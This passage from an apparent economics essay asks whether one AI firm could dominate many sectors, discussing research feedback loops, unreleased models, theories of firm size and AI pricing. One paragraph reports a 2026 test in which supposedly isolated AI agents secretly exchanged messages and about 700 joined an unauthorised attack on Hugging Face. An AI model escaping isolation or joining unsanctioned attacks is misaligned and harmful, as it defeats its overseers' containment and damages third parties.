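| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

A company could truthfully report that AI writes 80% of its code and still be far from a fivefold speed-up in research. Writing code is only part of research, and large experiments take time to run however quickly their code is written. The company also decides what counts as AI-written, so a self-reported share is weak evidence about the pace of its research.

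Independent tests avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI developed the MirrorCode benchmark with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In it, AI works alone for weeks at a time to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a best score of 56%. That would be a lot of engineering for an AI to do unaided, but copying a finished program is easier to define and check than finding a better way to train a model.

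Even a large speed-up in AI research may not sustain itself. Suppose each doubling of AI quality takes twice as much research as the one before. If each doubling makes research only 1.5 times as fast, the next doubling takes a third longer than the last. If it makes research 2.5 times as fast, successive doublings might take 12 months, then 9.6, then about 7.7. Progress accelerates only if research speed grows faster than the amount of research each doubling needs, and a single year's speed-up isn't enough to show whether it will.

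Epoch AI found that the record score on its index had risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, so the index doesn't yet show the accelerating pattern. This is only indirect evidence, because index points don't measure research speed and companies increased their spending on computing over the same period. AI assistance might also have kept progress steady while new ideas became harder to find. Christiano's revenue forecast doesn't rule out a large research speed-up soon, because the earlier estimate of generative AI sales, nearly $200 billion a year, is near the bottom of his range.

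The direct evidence that one firm's feedback loop has become self-sustaining is therefore weak. Such a loop also wouldn't guarantee that firm a growing lead, because a competitor whose AI speeds up research almost as much would get faster too. The firm's lead grows only if its extra speed outweighs what the competitor learns from it.

### What if the best model stays inside the firm?

All the delays above compare models that outsiders could test, and a firm may have a better model that it hasn't released. Suppose a leader uses a new model privately for six months before releasing it, and a competitor finishes and releases an equally good model four months after that. The measured delay is four months, but the real delay is ten. If the competitor had also kept its model private for six months before releasing it on the same date, the real delay would be four months, the same as the measured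 one. Secrecy makes a lead look shorter than it is only when the leader holds models back for longer than its rivals do.

A ten-month lead could make a big difference if AI research sped up. In the earlier example, the leader's AI would be 2.5 times as good as its rival's if quality tripled every year, but about 46 times as good if it grew a hundredfold every year. Keeping the model private would also stop others from training on its answers. The leader could use it to design the next model and keep learning from everyone else's published work.

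There is some evidence that firms hold models back. Epoch AI warned that its estimate of the open-weight delay might be too low, partly because leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The model list it used to study leads included one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, dated May 2026, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with no release date. Neither had an index score, so we can't tell from the list how far ahead of the released models they were.

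A few unreleased models don't show that a firm is deliberately keeping its best AI for internal use, because firms often need time to test a model or make it cheaper to run, and a system built for mathematicians may have little commercial value elsewhere. Better evidence would be a dated record of when each firm first used a model internally, how much computing power it gave that model for research, and when customers got an equally good one. If the delay between internal use and release kept growing at one firm but not at its competitors, public rankings would increasingly understate that firm's lead.

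## Would AI let one firm run businesses in every sector?

A firm with a secret lead in AI could profit from it by running its own drug companies, law practices and warehouses, but it would have to manage them all at once. Economists attribute the limits on what one firm can run mainly to the cost of management, weak incentives in large organisations, and headquarters' lack of local knowledge. AI could ease all three problems, but smaller firms would have AI too.

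### Why firms stop taking on more work

Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist alongside markets because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate and agree a contract. A manager can avoid many of these transaction costs by telling an employee what to do. But management has costs too, and they rise as a firm takes on more. Coase concluded that a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as making the deal on the market or leaving it to another firm.

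In 1967 Oliver Williamson modelled how much of an instruction is lost as it passes down a large firm's hierarchy. If each manager supervises ten people, and each level carries out 90% of what the level above intended, then in a firm with 1,000 front-line workers, instructions pass through three levels and about 73% of the original intention is carried out. With a million workers, there are six levels and the share falls to about 53%.

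Williamson later raised a harder puzzle. A large firm could buy a small one, leave it alone while it does well, and step in only when that would help. The combined firm should then do at least as well as the two separate ones, so firms could grow without limit. He called this selective intervention and argued that the large firm can't credibly promise it. After the purchase, it can shift costs onto the small firm's accounts or take away its best staff. The small firm's managers know this, so they have less reason to work for profits they may never receive.

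In 1945, Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning of whole economies because much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. This knowledge is out of date before anyone can report it. Prices let people act on it without sharing it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without needing to know why. A company's headquarters faces a smaller version of the planner's problem, though it can compare its internal costs with outside prices. A firm that ran nearly everything would have few outside prices to use for comparison.

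### The record of conglomerates

Conglomerates, which own businesses in unrelated industries, are the nearest thing to a test of these theories. Philip Berger and Eli Ofek (1995) valued each division of diversified American companies as if it were a typical independent firm in its industry, then compared the total with the company's actual market value. Between 1986 and 1991, diversified companies were worth 13% to 15% less than that total. The loss was smaller when the divisions were in related industries.

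Later studies cast doubt on how much of this discount came from diversification. John Graham, Michael Lemmon and Jack Wolf (2002) followed several hundred expanding firms and found that many had bought businesses that were already valued low for their industry. Belén Villalonga (2004) replaced the companies' own descriptions of their divisions with government data on individual workplaces. She found a premium with this data in a sample where the usual data showed a discount.

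Antoinette Schoar (2002) measured the productivity of factories instead of share prices. Factories owned by diversified firms were about 7% more productive than comparable ones. But when a firm diversified further, its overall productivity fell, because the factories it already owned became less productive even as the ones it bought improved. This is what we would expect if managers have limited attention and spend it on their newest purchase.

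So diversification doesn't ruin firms, but these studies don't show the large advantage a firm would need to keep taking over new industries. But human managers ran all these conglomerates, and an AI firm might not be as short of attention as they were.

### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's objection by turning local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere and by letting one decision-maker process much more of it.

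The model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example of two cafés in a chain. Everyone decides how much effort to invest before they bargain over the proceeds, and no contract can specify that effort. Ownership matters because a manager who owns her café can still run it if the bargaining fails.

Suppose at first that running a café takes no special local knowledge. The best choice of owner then depends on two numbers:

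- λ (lambda) is how many times as valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters runs both cafés together.
- α (alpha) is the fraction of the value of her effort that a manager can realise without headquarters.

The model splits the proceeds according to what each person adds to every group that could form. A manager's reward for extra effort includes one sixth of what it adds when she works with headquarters alone. If she owns the café, it also includes half of what the effort adds when she works by herself. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or

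*λ > 1 + 3α*

If a manager can realise 20% of the value alone, coordination has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can be better even when coordination adds somewhat less.

Now suppose that running a café takes knowledge of the neighbourhood that only its manager has. The ovens are useless to headquarters without her, so owning them gives it no extra incentive to invest. It also takes away her fallback. Local ownership is then always better, as Hayek would have expected.

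AI can reverse this result by making the manager's knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig gave the example of Walmart, where central analysts can use detailed sales data to learn what only a local shopkeeper once knew about stock and customers. If headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the ovens, the choice again depends on whether λ exceeds 1 + 3α.

Headquarters must also be able to use what it receives. If a chain has *N* cafés and headquarters can process information about only *K* of them, central ownership is sure to be better when

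*λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))*

The table applies this to a chain of 100 cafés whose managers can each realise 20% of the value alone.

| Cafés headquarters can process | How many times as valuable coordination must make a manager's effort |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

Better AI raises *K*, so central ownership becomes worthwhile even when the gains from coordination are much smaller. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predicted larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

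The argument is much stronger for a chain of cafés than for a firm that owns cafés and steelworks, because cafés can share recipes, suppliers and delivery vans, while a café and a steelworks have very little to coordinate. The model assumes the same λ for every combination of businesses. If combining unrelated businesses makes their managers' effort only 5% more valuable, the formula guarantees that a large firm should own them only if the managers could realise less than about 5% of the value on their own.

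The model also rules out local managers working together without headquarters, although two independent cafés can easily agree to share a van. AI could also carry knowledge the other way, from headquarters to local businesses. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledged that this may make independent ownership practical where it wasn't before. For example, a café owner has less reason to join a chain if an AI provides all the expertise of the chain's buyers.

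They listed other conditions that favour local decisions:

- The decision depends on rare cases with little data, or on perception and physical skill that machines lack.
- It has to be made faster than a signal can travel to headquarters and back, as in some financial trading.
- Circumstances arise that nobody foresaw in a contract, which can happen between AIs as well as between people.
- The law limits mergers or the pooling of data, or requires a licensed human professional.
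- People simply want a human to decide, for example when a judge passes sentence.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expected most of these cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. That seems likely for rare cases and slow communication, but the legal limits could become stricter if a single firm started taking over one industry after another.

### A threshold for giant firms

A newer model concerns the size of firms rather than who should own what. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguished between competence, which is skill at particular tasks, and coordination, which is the ability to work well with others. All three work at Google DeepMind. Their main assumptions are:

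- Firms can employ people, AI copies or both. The number of people is fixed, but anyone can rent as many identical AI copies as they like at a set price.
- Greater competence raises output by the same percentage in small and large firms. Coordination determines how output per worker changes as a firm grows.
- Demand for each product is limited, so at some point buyers won't take any more even if it's free.
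- Actual or threatened competition keeps every firm at break-even.

In their worked example, a firm with *m* workers, human or AI, produces

*output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)*

*L* is the firm's competence. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last term is the net cost of coordination, where *y* is the workers' average coordination score. If *y* is below 1, the cost eventually outweighs the gain, and output per worker is highest at

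*best size = φ/(1 − y) − 1*

Imas and colleagues set φ to 1.75, which gives these sizes:

| Coordination score (*y*) | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

They called this formula a little "ad hoc", but they proved their main results for a broader class of formulas. *L* doesn't appear in the expression for the best size, so an AI that becomes ten times as good at every task makes a firm far more productive without giving it a reason to grow.

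A firm with very competent AI can also lose to ordinary people who work together. In one example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. Weak skills hold back strong ones, so each person has a competence of only 1.8 alone. Together they average 5 at both tasks, which gives them a competence of 5. An AI that scores 4 at both tasks beats either person but not the pair. A general-purpose AI firm entering a new industry would be competing with companies full of people whose skills complement each other in this way.

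The giant firm appears when the AI's coordination score passes 1. Below that threshold, a growing market gains more firms of limited size, and each firm's share shrinks towards zero. Above it, output per copy keeps rising as an all-AI firm grows, and in a very large market one firm does almost all the production.

How much this matters depends on how far past the threshold the AI gets. For a large all-AI firm, total cost rises roughly in proportion to output raised to the power 1/*y*, where *y* is the AI's score. Two equal firms would spend about 6.5% more than one firm to supply the same market if the score were 1.1, but only 0.7% more if it were 1.01. A competitor could make up for such a small difference by knowing its customers slightly better. The sudden jump to a single firm applies to markets of unlimited size, and the change could be gradual in real ones.

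As coordination improves further, the giant firm starts to need fewer AI copies, though it can still supply the whole market. Leaving out constants, producing a million units takes a million copies at a score of 1, about 100,000 at 1.2 and about 10,000 at 1.5. Customers buy somewhat more as the product gets cheaper, but they soon have enough, so the number of copies still falls.

Even if all the assumptions hold, this falls well short of one firm capturing the economy. Imas and colleagues modelled each market separately. Good coordination would produce a giant firm in every large market, but they gave no reason to expect the same firm in each. The giant firm in their model also only breaks even. If it rents all its computers and employs nobody, it pays its suppliers as much as it earns, so its value added is zero.

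Current evidence puts AI coordination below the threshold, and the giant firm won't appear if it stays there. Imas and colleagues cited estimates by Toby Ord that correspond to scores of 0.48 to 0.68, meaning that doubling a team of AI agents raises its output by about 40% to 60%. They noted that these estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner. They also cited tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks. Those tests date from 2025, so they are a poor guide to how long the weakness will last.

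An incident in July 2026 suggests that such a firm would need agents that keep to their assigned work as well as coordinate. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Besides these technical problems, Imas and colleagues expected regulation, limited capacity, rigid supply contracts and competition between AI providers to make it harder for a single giant firm to emerge.

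### Firms with copied managers

Some people who follow AI closely think that automated firms will pass any such threshold easily. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel argued that most people think too much about how clever each AI will be and too little about what many AIs can do together. Developers can copy an AI with everything it has learned, and may be able to merge what different copies learn. Patel was only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

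Patel discussed the idea in a 2025 interview with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. (Patel has invested in it.) He pointed out that a good team in a human firm eventually breaks up as people leave, and nobody can reproduce it elsewhere, but an AI firm could copy the whole team. Patel thought this would let firms evolve much faster, because successful ones could make accurate copies of themselves.

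He also imagined an enormous AI version of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, running on $100 billion of computing a year. Its copies would review every piece of code, answer every customer, and report back to a central version, which would combine what they learned. If each level of Williamson's hierarchy carried out 99%, rather than 90%, of what the level above intended, about 94% of the original intention would remain after six levels.

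Erdil expected AI to help with incentives as well, since a developer can choose an AI's goals through training, while an employer has to choose among workers who already have their own. This bears on Williamson's puzzle, because a manager who doesn't work for a share of the profits doesn't need a promise that headquarters will leave those profits alone. Patel thought sharing information across a large organisation was a bigger problem than incentives. Erdil agreed, though he suspected companies need a shared vision partly because their incentives are poor.

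AI managers that can be copied make size less of a handicap, but smaller firms can use them too. If a steel company can rent an AI manager as good as the giant's, the giant gains little by owning the steel company. Erdil argued that size might still help because a firm with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, so its output more than doubles. This advantage comes from the size of the AI business, and a developer could also spread its training costs by selling the model to every sector.

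Copying also has disadvantages. A commenter on Patel's essay at Dwarkesh Podcast pointed out that a mistake in one copy would quickly spread to the rest. Another objected to the cost, estimating that all the AI computing clusters in the United States could run the equivalent of only a few tens of millions of workers. With a fixed budget, two agents sharing a project each get half the computing and also have to communicate, so a single agent is cheaper if it is fast enough. Someone replied that coordination between AIs should cost almost nothing, and that there would eventually be enough computing for billions of them.

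### Could a firm plan the whole economy?

A firm that ran businesses in every sector would in effect be a central planner. Besiroglu gave two reasons why central planning might work better after AGI than it did in the twentieth century. An AI firm could collect data from sensors everywhere and process it centrally, whereas people process information where they gather it. A planning AI could also be far larger than the AIs carrying out its plans, while chief executives don't have much bigger brains than their employees. Erdil added that markets exist partly to give people incentives, which AIs might not need.

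Even so, Erdil guessed that central planning would probably not be the best arrangement, and doubted that anyone had thought about the question in much detail. The same technology that improves planning also makes the economy larger and more complicated. Patel gave the example of Apple, which could probably plan the economy of the ancient city of Uruk with all its present computers but couldn't plan today's world economy.

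An AI planner should be compared with all the other AIs making decisions at the same time, rather than with the present economy. If the planner has 5% of the world's computing power, the rest of the economy can do nineteen times as much thinking. The planner could win only if it coordinated its decisions well enough to make up for the difference. A planner with most of the world's computing power would be in a much better position, but it would already have taken over much of the economy.

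Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, acknowledged that an all-knowing AI planner could make firms obsolete. But they said that dividing scarce resources among many people with different wishes is a hard computing problem even for very advanced systems.

### Cheaper deals between firms

AI could also make deals between separate firms cheaper. If it lowers the cost of those deals more than the cost of managing work within a firm, firms will become narrower. Coase made the same point about the telephone in 1937.

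An AI agent could compare thousands of suppliers, negotiate with them and check their work. Imas and colleagues cite Shahidi and others (2025) on whether such agents might nearly eliminate the costs of searching and contracting, which Shahidi and colleagues call a "Coasean Singularity". The model Imas and colleagues use has no transaction costs between firms, so it can't be used to determine which effect would be larger.

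If AI reduces the cost of managing production and the cost of arranging deals by the same percentage, firms could even buy more from outside. Suppose a specialist makes a part slightly more cheaply than a large firm can. If AI halves both costs, the large firm might start buying the part instead of making it.

| | Make the part | Buy it from a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of production | $100.00 | $97.00 |
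| Managing it or arranging the deal, before AI | $10.00 | $15.00 |
| Total before AI | $110.00 | $112.00 |
| Managing it or arranging the deal, with AI | $5.00 | $7.50 |
| Total with AI | $105.00 | $104.50 |

Buying the part is now cheaper for the large firm than making it, which was not the case before. As both kinds of coordination get cheaper, differences in production costs matter more, and these often favour specialists. But if AI also cut the firm's own production cost to $97, making the part would still be cheaper. The outcome therefore depends on whether a general-purpose AI can match specialists at their own work.

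If it can match them exactly, and large firms are neither better nor worse at coordination, the economy produces the same output whether one firm does everything or thousands of firms do, as Imas and colleagues proved. Efficiency would then neither help one firm own everything nor stop it, and the outcome would depend on finance, law and control over scarce inputs.

Chatterji and colleagues added secrecy to the comparison. Firms often keep work in-house for fear that a supplier will learn their methods. If AI can work out a competitor's methods anyway, keeping the work in-house doesn't protect those methods, and firms may outsource more. They also saw reasons why either start-ups or large firms could adopt AI fastest. Start-ups don't have old procedures to replace, but large firms may have better access to computing and closer relationships with AI developers. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief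 economist when the paper appeared, though OpenAI didn't support the work.

### AI adoption and firm size so far

The early evidence on AI and employment points towards smaller firms. Research cited by Imas and colleagues, including a 2026 paper by Kim and Koning, found that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time. These start-ups also have flatter hierarchies, with shares of managers and entry-level workers about 15% lower. In other research Imas and colleagues cited, software developers using AI worked in smaller groups, and one person with AI produced work as good as that of a two-person team without it. Established firms that adopted AI, however, seem to have moved people between roles without employing fewer overall.

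These numbers include only human employees. By Imas and colleagues' definition, a start-up with 75 employees and 1,000 AI agents is much larger than one with 100 employees and no agents. They therefore want researchers to count the computing that firms rent as well as their staff. Comparing start-ups also can't establish that AI made them smaller, because founders who want a small company may be more likely to build it around AI.

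Measured by sales, US industries have become more concentrated. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reported that the four largest retailers' share of US retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the US private sector, the average share held by an industry's four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown larger and gained market share, mainly by increasing sales rather than staff.

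Most of that growth came before today's AI, and it shows firms becoming larger within an industry, not spreading across all of them. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies, one of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples, used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The system let the company run many cookie shops from headquarters, but it would not have helped it run an unrelated business, such as a car wash.

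Experiments with AI managers have had mixed results. In 2025, Anthropic let one of its models make the key decisions for a small online shop, which lost money after the model made some absurd choices. Imas and colleagues noted that AI-run shops tend to get worse over long periods unless people build a lot of supporting software. An AI that struggles with one shop is far from able to run a conglomerate, although AI has improved a great deal since the first of these trials.

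Private equity may be a better model for how an AI firm could spread. Private equity investors have bought small businesses in trades such as optometry and car washing and merged them into chains. These add-on purchases rose from 43% of US buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. The investors can own businesses in many industries without managing them as a single organisation. An AI firm could do the same and let all its businesses use its private model. It would need a lot of capital and a lasting lead in AI, but it wouldn't need a central planner.

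## Who keeps the gains when AI is sold to every sector?

An AI firm that doesn't want to own cafés and steelworks can sell its AI to the people who run them. It avoids the trouble of managing many businesses, but it has to share the gains with its customers. A simple model of this route is

*AI revenue = value of the work the AI does × fraction of that value the seller can charge*

The value of work done by AI is the most that customers would pay for it, which is usually what they would otherwise pay people to do it. The share of that value the AI firm keeps depends on the customers' alternatives.

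### How competition sets the fraction

Suppose employers pay people $100 each for a certain kind of job and need 10 billion such jobs a year, worth $1 trillion in total. An AI can do the job with $10 of computing. Customers will buy it only if they gain at least as much as they would from their next-best option, so

*highest price = $100 − customer's gain from the next-best option*

If one firm has a monopoly on AI, its customers' next-best option is to keep paying people $100 per job, which gains them nothing. If a second firm sells a model that is nearly as good, competition can push that firm's price down to its computing cost of $10 per job. Correcting the model's mistakes costs another $5, so customers would gain $85 per job by using it. A free model a few months behind also needs $10 of computing, and correcting its mistakes costs $20, so customers would gain $70.

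| Customers' next-best option | Highest price per job | Seller's yearly revenue | Left after computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (the seller is a monopolist) | $100 | $1,000 billion | $900 billion |
| A nearly equal rival | $15 | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| A free model a few months behind | $30 | $300 billion | $200 billion |

The AI does the same work in every row, but the monopolist has eighteen times as much money left after paying for computing as the firm with a close rival. If the rivals' models were equally good, the price would fall to $10, and neither firm would have money left for training.

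In a $120 trillion economy that grows by 3% a year, half of the growth is $1.8 trillion. If the firm's value added is roughly its revenue minus computing costs, a monopolist's AI would have to take over another $2 trillion of work each year for the firm to capture that much. If customers could use the free model instead, the firm's AI would have to take over $9 trillion of new work a year. If they could use the close rival's AI, it would have to take over $36 trillion, or 30% of the economy's output.

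Free models also catch up on any particular job. Suppose the leader's AI learns to do another $2 trillion of annual work every year, and free models can do the same work equally well six months later. (Recent open-weight models have been roughly four to ten months behind.) The leader is then the only AI supplier for about $1 trillion of work at any time, and it earns little beyond computing costs on the rest. Its revenue from exclusive work stays at $1 trillion a year, even after its AI has taken over most jobs. That revenue would grow only if the leader automated more new work each year than the year before, or if free models fell further behind.

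### What favours a single seller

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra have made the best-known economic case that AI could end up with very few sellers. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), they argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They expected intense competition among less capable models. In a 2025 article, *Concentrating Intelligence*, they described the leading firms also competing fiercely, but still thought economies of scale could concentrate the market later.

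The main reason one firm might end up supplying every sector is the fixed cost of training. Suppose a model costs $20 billion a year to develop and $10 per job to run. One firm doing all 10 billion jobs a year has an average cost of $12 per job, while two firms splitting the jobs equally have an average cost of $14. If the two compete the price down to $10, each loses the $20 billion it spends on development, and one may leave the market.

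The number of firms that can survive depends on the size of the market as well as the cost of training. A market that leaves $50 billion a year after computing costs can support two firms with $20 billion training bills, while one that leaves $500 billion could support 25. So as spending on AI grows, the market can support more sellers, unless the cost of staying at the frontier grows just as quickly.

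The cost of adapting AI to each customer also favours large sellers. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery whose five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of building a computer vision system. Across the US economy, tasks that account for only 23% of the pay for visual work would be worth automating if each firm built its own system. If suppliers sold systems to whole industries at competitive prices, that share could reach 88%. These estimates are for older computer vision systems. Today's general models often need much less adaptation, so the advantage of scale may be smaller now.

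Price discrimination means charging customers different prices based on what the same thing is worth to them. Suppose a job is worth $100 to a law firm and $20 to a call centre, and costs $10 to run. A monopolist with one price does best by charging $100, which loses the call centre and leaves a profit of $90. If it can charge each customer separately, it does both jobs and makes a profit of $100. AI firms sell models at different prices and negotiate with large buyers. This raises the fraction of the value to customers that they can charge, but a close rival would still limit the law firm's price to about $15.

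Switching costs raise that limit. If moving to the rival would cost the law firm the equivalent of $20 per job, its current supplier can charge $35 instead of $15. Customers who expect this will want a discount before they commit, which offsets some of the supplier's later profit.

A seller with more customers may also learn more from them. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), this feedback can tip the market into natural monopoly if usage data improve a model a lot and stay useful for long enough. In a simplified version, if 1% more data raises a firm's sales by 0.5%, and data grow in proportion to sales, a 10% lead grows to 20% and stops there. If 1% more data raises sales by more than 1%, the lead keeps growing until the rival is gone. Nobody has measured well how much extra data raises an AI firm's sales. Sellers gain less of this advantage from models that learn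 mainly from public text and from data made by other models.

So far, customers seem willing to switch. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* cites a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, in which OpenAI's share of business spending on access to language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025. Anthropic's share rose from 12% to 40%, and Google's reached 21%. Together the three firms have 88% of this market, but it is still competitive, since the leader lost almost half its share in two years. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning against inferring market power from concentration alone. A few firms may have most of the sales simply because their products are better.

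### How much innovators kept in the past

William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 how much of the benefit of new technology American firms had kept as extra profit. He reasoned that if innovators keep much of the benefit, profits should be unusually high when productivity grows quickly. If competitors soon copy them, prices should fall along with costs, and customers should get the gains. He compared profits with productivity growth in US business outside farming from 1948 to 2001.

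Nordhaus concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations to society. They kept about 7% at first, and he judged that this share shrank by about 20% a year as others caught up. If the innovation itself stays useful forever, then

*share kept over the long run = initial share × r / (r + d)*

where *r* is the rate at which people discount future gains and *d* is the rate at which the innovator's share shrinks. With an initial share of 7%, *d* at 20% and *r* at about 9%, the result is 2.2%. An AI firm that kept half of the benefit at first, and whose share shrank by only 5% a year, would keep 32%.

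Nordhaus's figure is an average over everything that raised productivity, including ideas nobody owned, so it doesn't rule out one exceptional firm keeping much more. He also used productivity growth as a stand-in for innovation, although better education and other changes raise productivity too. His data end before companies like Google and Facebook became large. He measured only profit above the normal return on investment, whereas an AI firm's value added would also include its engineers' pay and the ordinary return on its computers. The firm could therefore account for a large share of output while keeping a small part of the benefit.

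His result is still a useful starting point. Someone who expects an AI firm to keep most of the benefit of its AI should explain why competitors will copy it so much more slowly than they copied earlier inventions.

### Falling prices

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen rapidly. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 put the price of using a model as good as the original ChatGPT at $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. (A token is a short piece of text, and AI firms usually charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes.) Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test.

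Sellers' own price lists look very different. OpenAI was due to retire several older models on 11 December 2026. The table uses prices from TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* to calculate the cost of reading a million tokens and writing 200,000 across many short requests.

| Retiring model | Cost | Replacement OpenAI recommends | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $3.25 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $4.00 |
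| GPT-5 mini | $0.65 | GPT-6.1 Terra | $2.00 |
| GPT-5 nano | $0.13 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 |

Every recommended replacement is a better model but costs more. Customers who don't need a better model can choose a cheaper one. Someone who used GPT-5 mini to sort emails might find that Luna does it well enough for less than a third of the price. But once OpenAI shuts down the old model, nobody can keep buying it at the old price. Customers who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it because its developer can't withdraw their copy.

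Buyers have responded to better models by using far more AI. Customers who were already paying Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much with it, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Sellers' revenue has kept growing even as prices for old abilities fall, because sellers keep adding new abilities that customers will pay for.

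### AI firms' costs and their suppliers

Anthropic first published detailed accounts in October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company needs before it sells shares to the public. It had a net loss of $80.7 billion in six months, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Most of the loss was an accounting charge on money investors had lent Anthropic that would convert into shares. Accounting rules count the rising value of those shares as a loss.

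In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. The Indian Express put its operating loss at $693 million. For every $100 of revenue, it spent $55 on computing and about $49 on everything else. A year earlier, it had spent $201 on computing alone for every $100 of revenue.

If Anthropic bought most of its computing from other companies, its value added was at most about 45% of its revenue, and lower still after subtracting other purchases such as advertising and legal advice. The business was close to breaking even, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent over the half-year. Anthropic's figures have improved greatly since 2025, but they are still far from those of the monopolist in the earlier table, which had $90 left from every $100 after paying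 for computing.

In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026) argues that AI firms' high revenue per employee mostly reflects pricing power and control of infrastructure, and shouldn't count as evidence of greater output. Anthropic's accounts fit this argument only partly, because they show losses, and a firm with strong pricing power would normally make a profit. Anthropic could still have such power, since a fast-growing firm may choose to spend its margin on training the next model.

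For now, the suppliers earn much more revenue than the AI developers. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, reported data-centre revenue of $89 billion for the three months to 26 July 2026. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $8 billion a quarter in the first half of the year. Epoch AI puts the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading AI developers, at about $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, which is less than a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia had about 75% of its revenue left after the cost of making its products.

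Nvidia's sales don't all come out of AI developers' revenue. Companies such as Meta and Google buy AI hardware for their own products, and a data centre bought this year will serve customers for several years. Part of Nvidia's income therefore depends on how much demand other companies expect. Its sales could fall even while AI revenue keeps rising if those companies have bought too much, but if chips stay scarce, Nvidia can keep taking a large share of what AI users pay.

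Anthropic has already promised a lot of its future revenue to suppliers. Its contracts for computing and other infrastructure could total $807 billion, according to a New York Times tally reported by Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. They include a $110 billion deal with Amazon that lasts until 2036. Anthropic can cancel some contracts, but it has to pay for others even if it doesn't need the computers. Commitments this large protect Anthropic from new competitors, because few companies can match them, but they leave it more exposed if prices fall.

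### When does it pay to replace customers?

An AI firm might hope to earn more by taking over its customers' business. Suppose an industry sells $50 billion of services a year. It pays $10 billion for AI and $30 billion for everything else, and keeps $10 billion as profit. The AI firm spends $5 billion on computing to supply the AI, so it keeps $5 billion as profit.

If the AI firm had no rivals, it could raise its price until the industry's profit was gone. It would then charge $20 billion and make $15 billion. It would make less by replacing the whole industry if it were new to the work and its non-computing costs were 20% higher than its customers'. Sales of $50 billion, minus $5 billion of computing costs and $36 billion of other costs, would leave $9 billion. Economists associated with the University of Chicago argued more generally that a monopoly supplier can often collect all the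 available profit through its price, so it gains nothing by also doing its customers' work.

Now suppose rivals keep the AI price at $10 billion, and the firm enters the industry and wins 30% of it. It makes $2.7 billion from its new business and up to $3.5 billion from selling AI to the firms that still have the other 70%. That could total $6.2 billion, which is better than the original $5 billion. But if the firm loses more than about a third of those AI sales to another supplier, it would have done better not to enter.

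Competing with customers in one industry also puts the firm's sales to other industries at risk, because customers in every other industry will wonder whether they are next. If the firm makes $50 billion a year from those sales, losing 2.4% of that would cancel the gain. A general-purpose AI firm therefore has a stronger reason than most suppliers not to compete with its customers.

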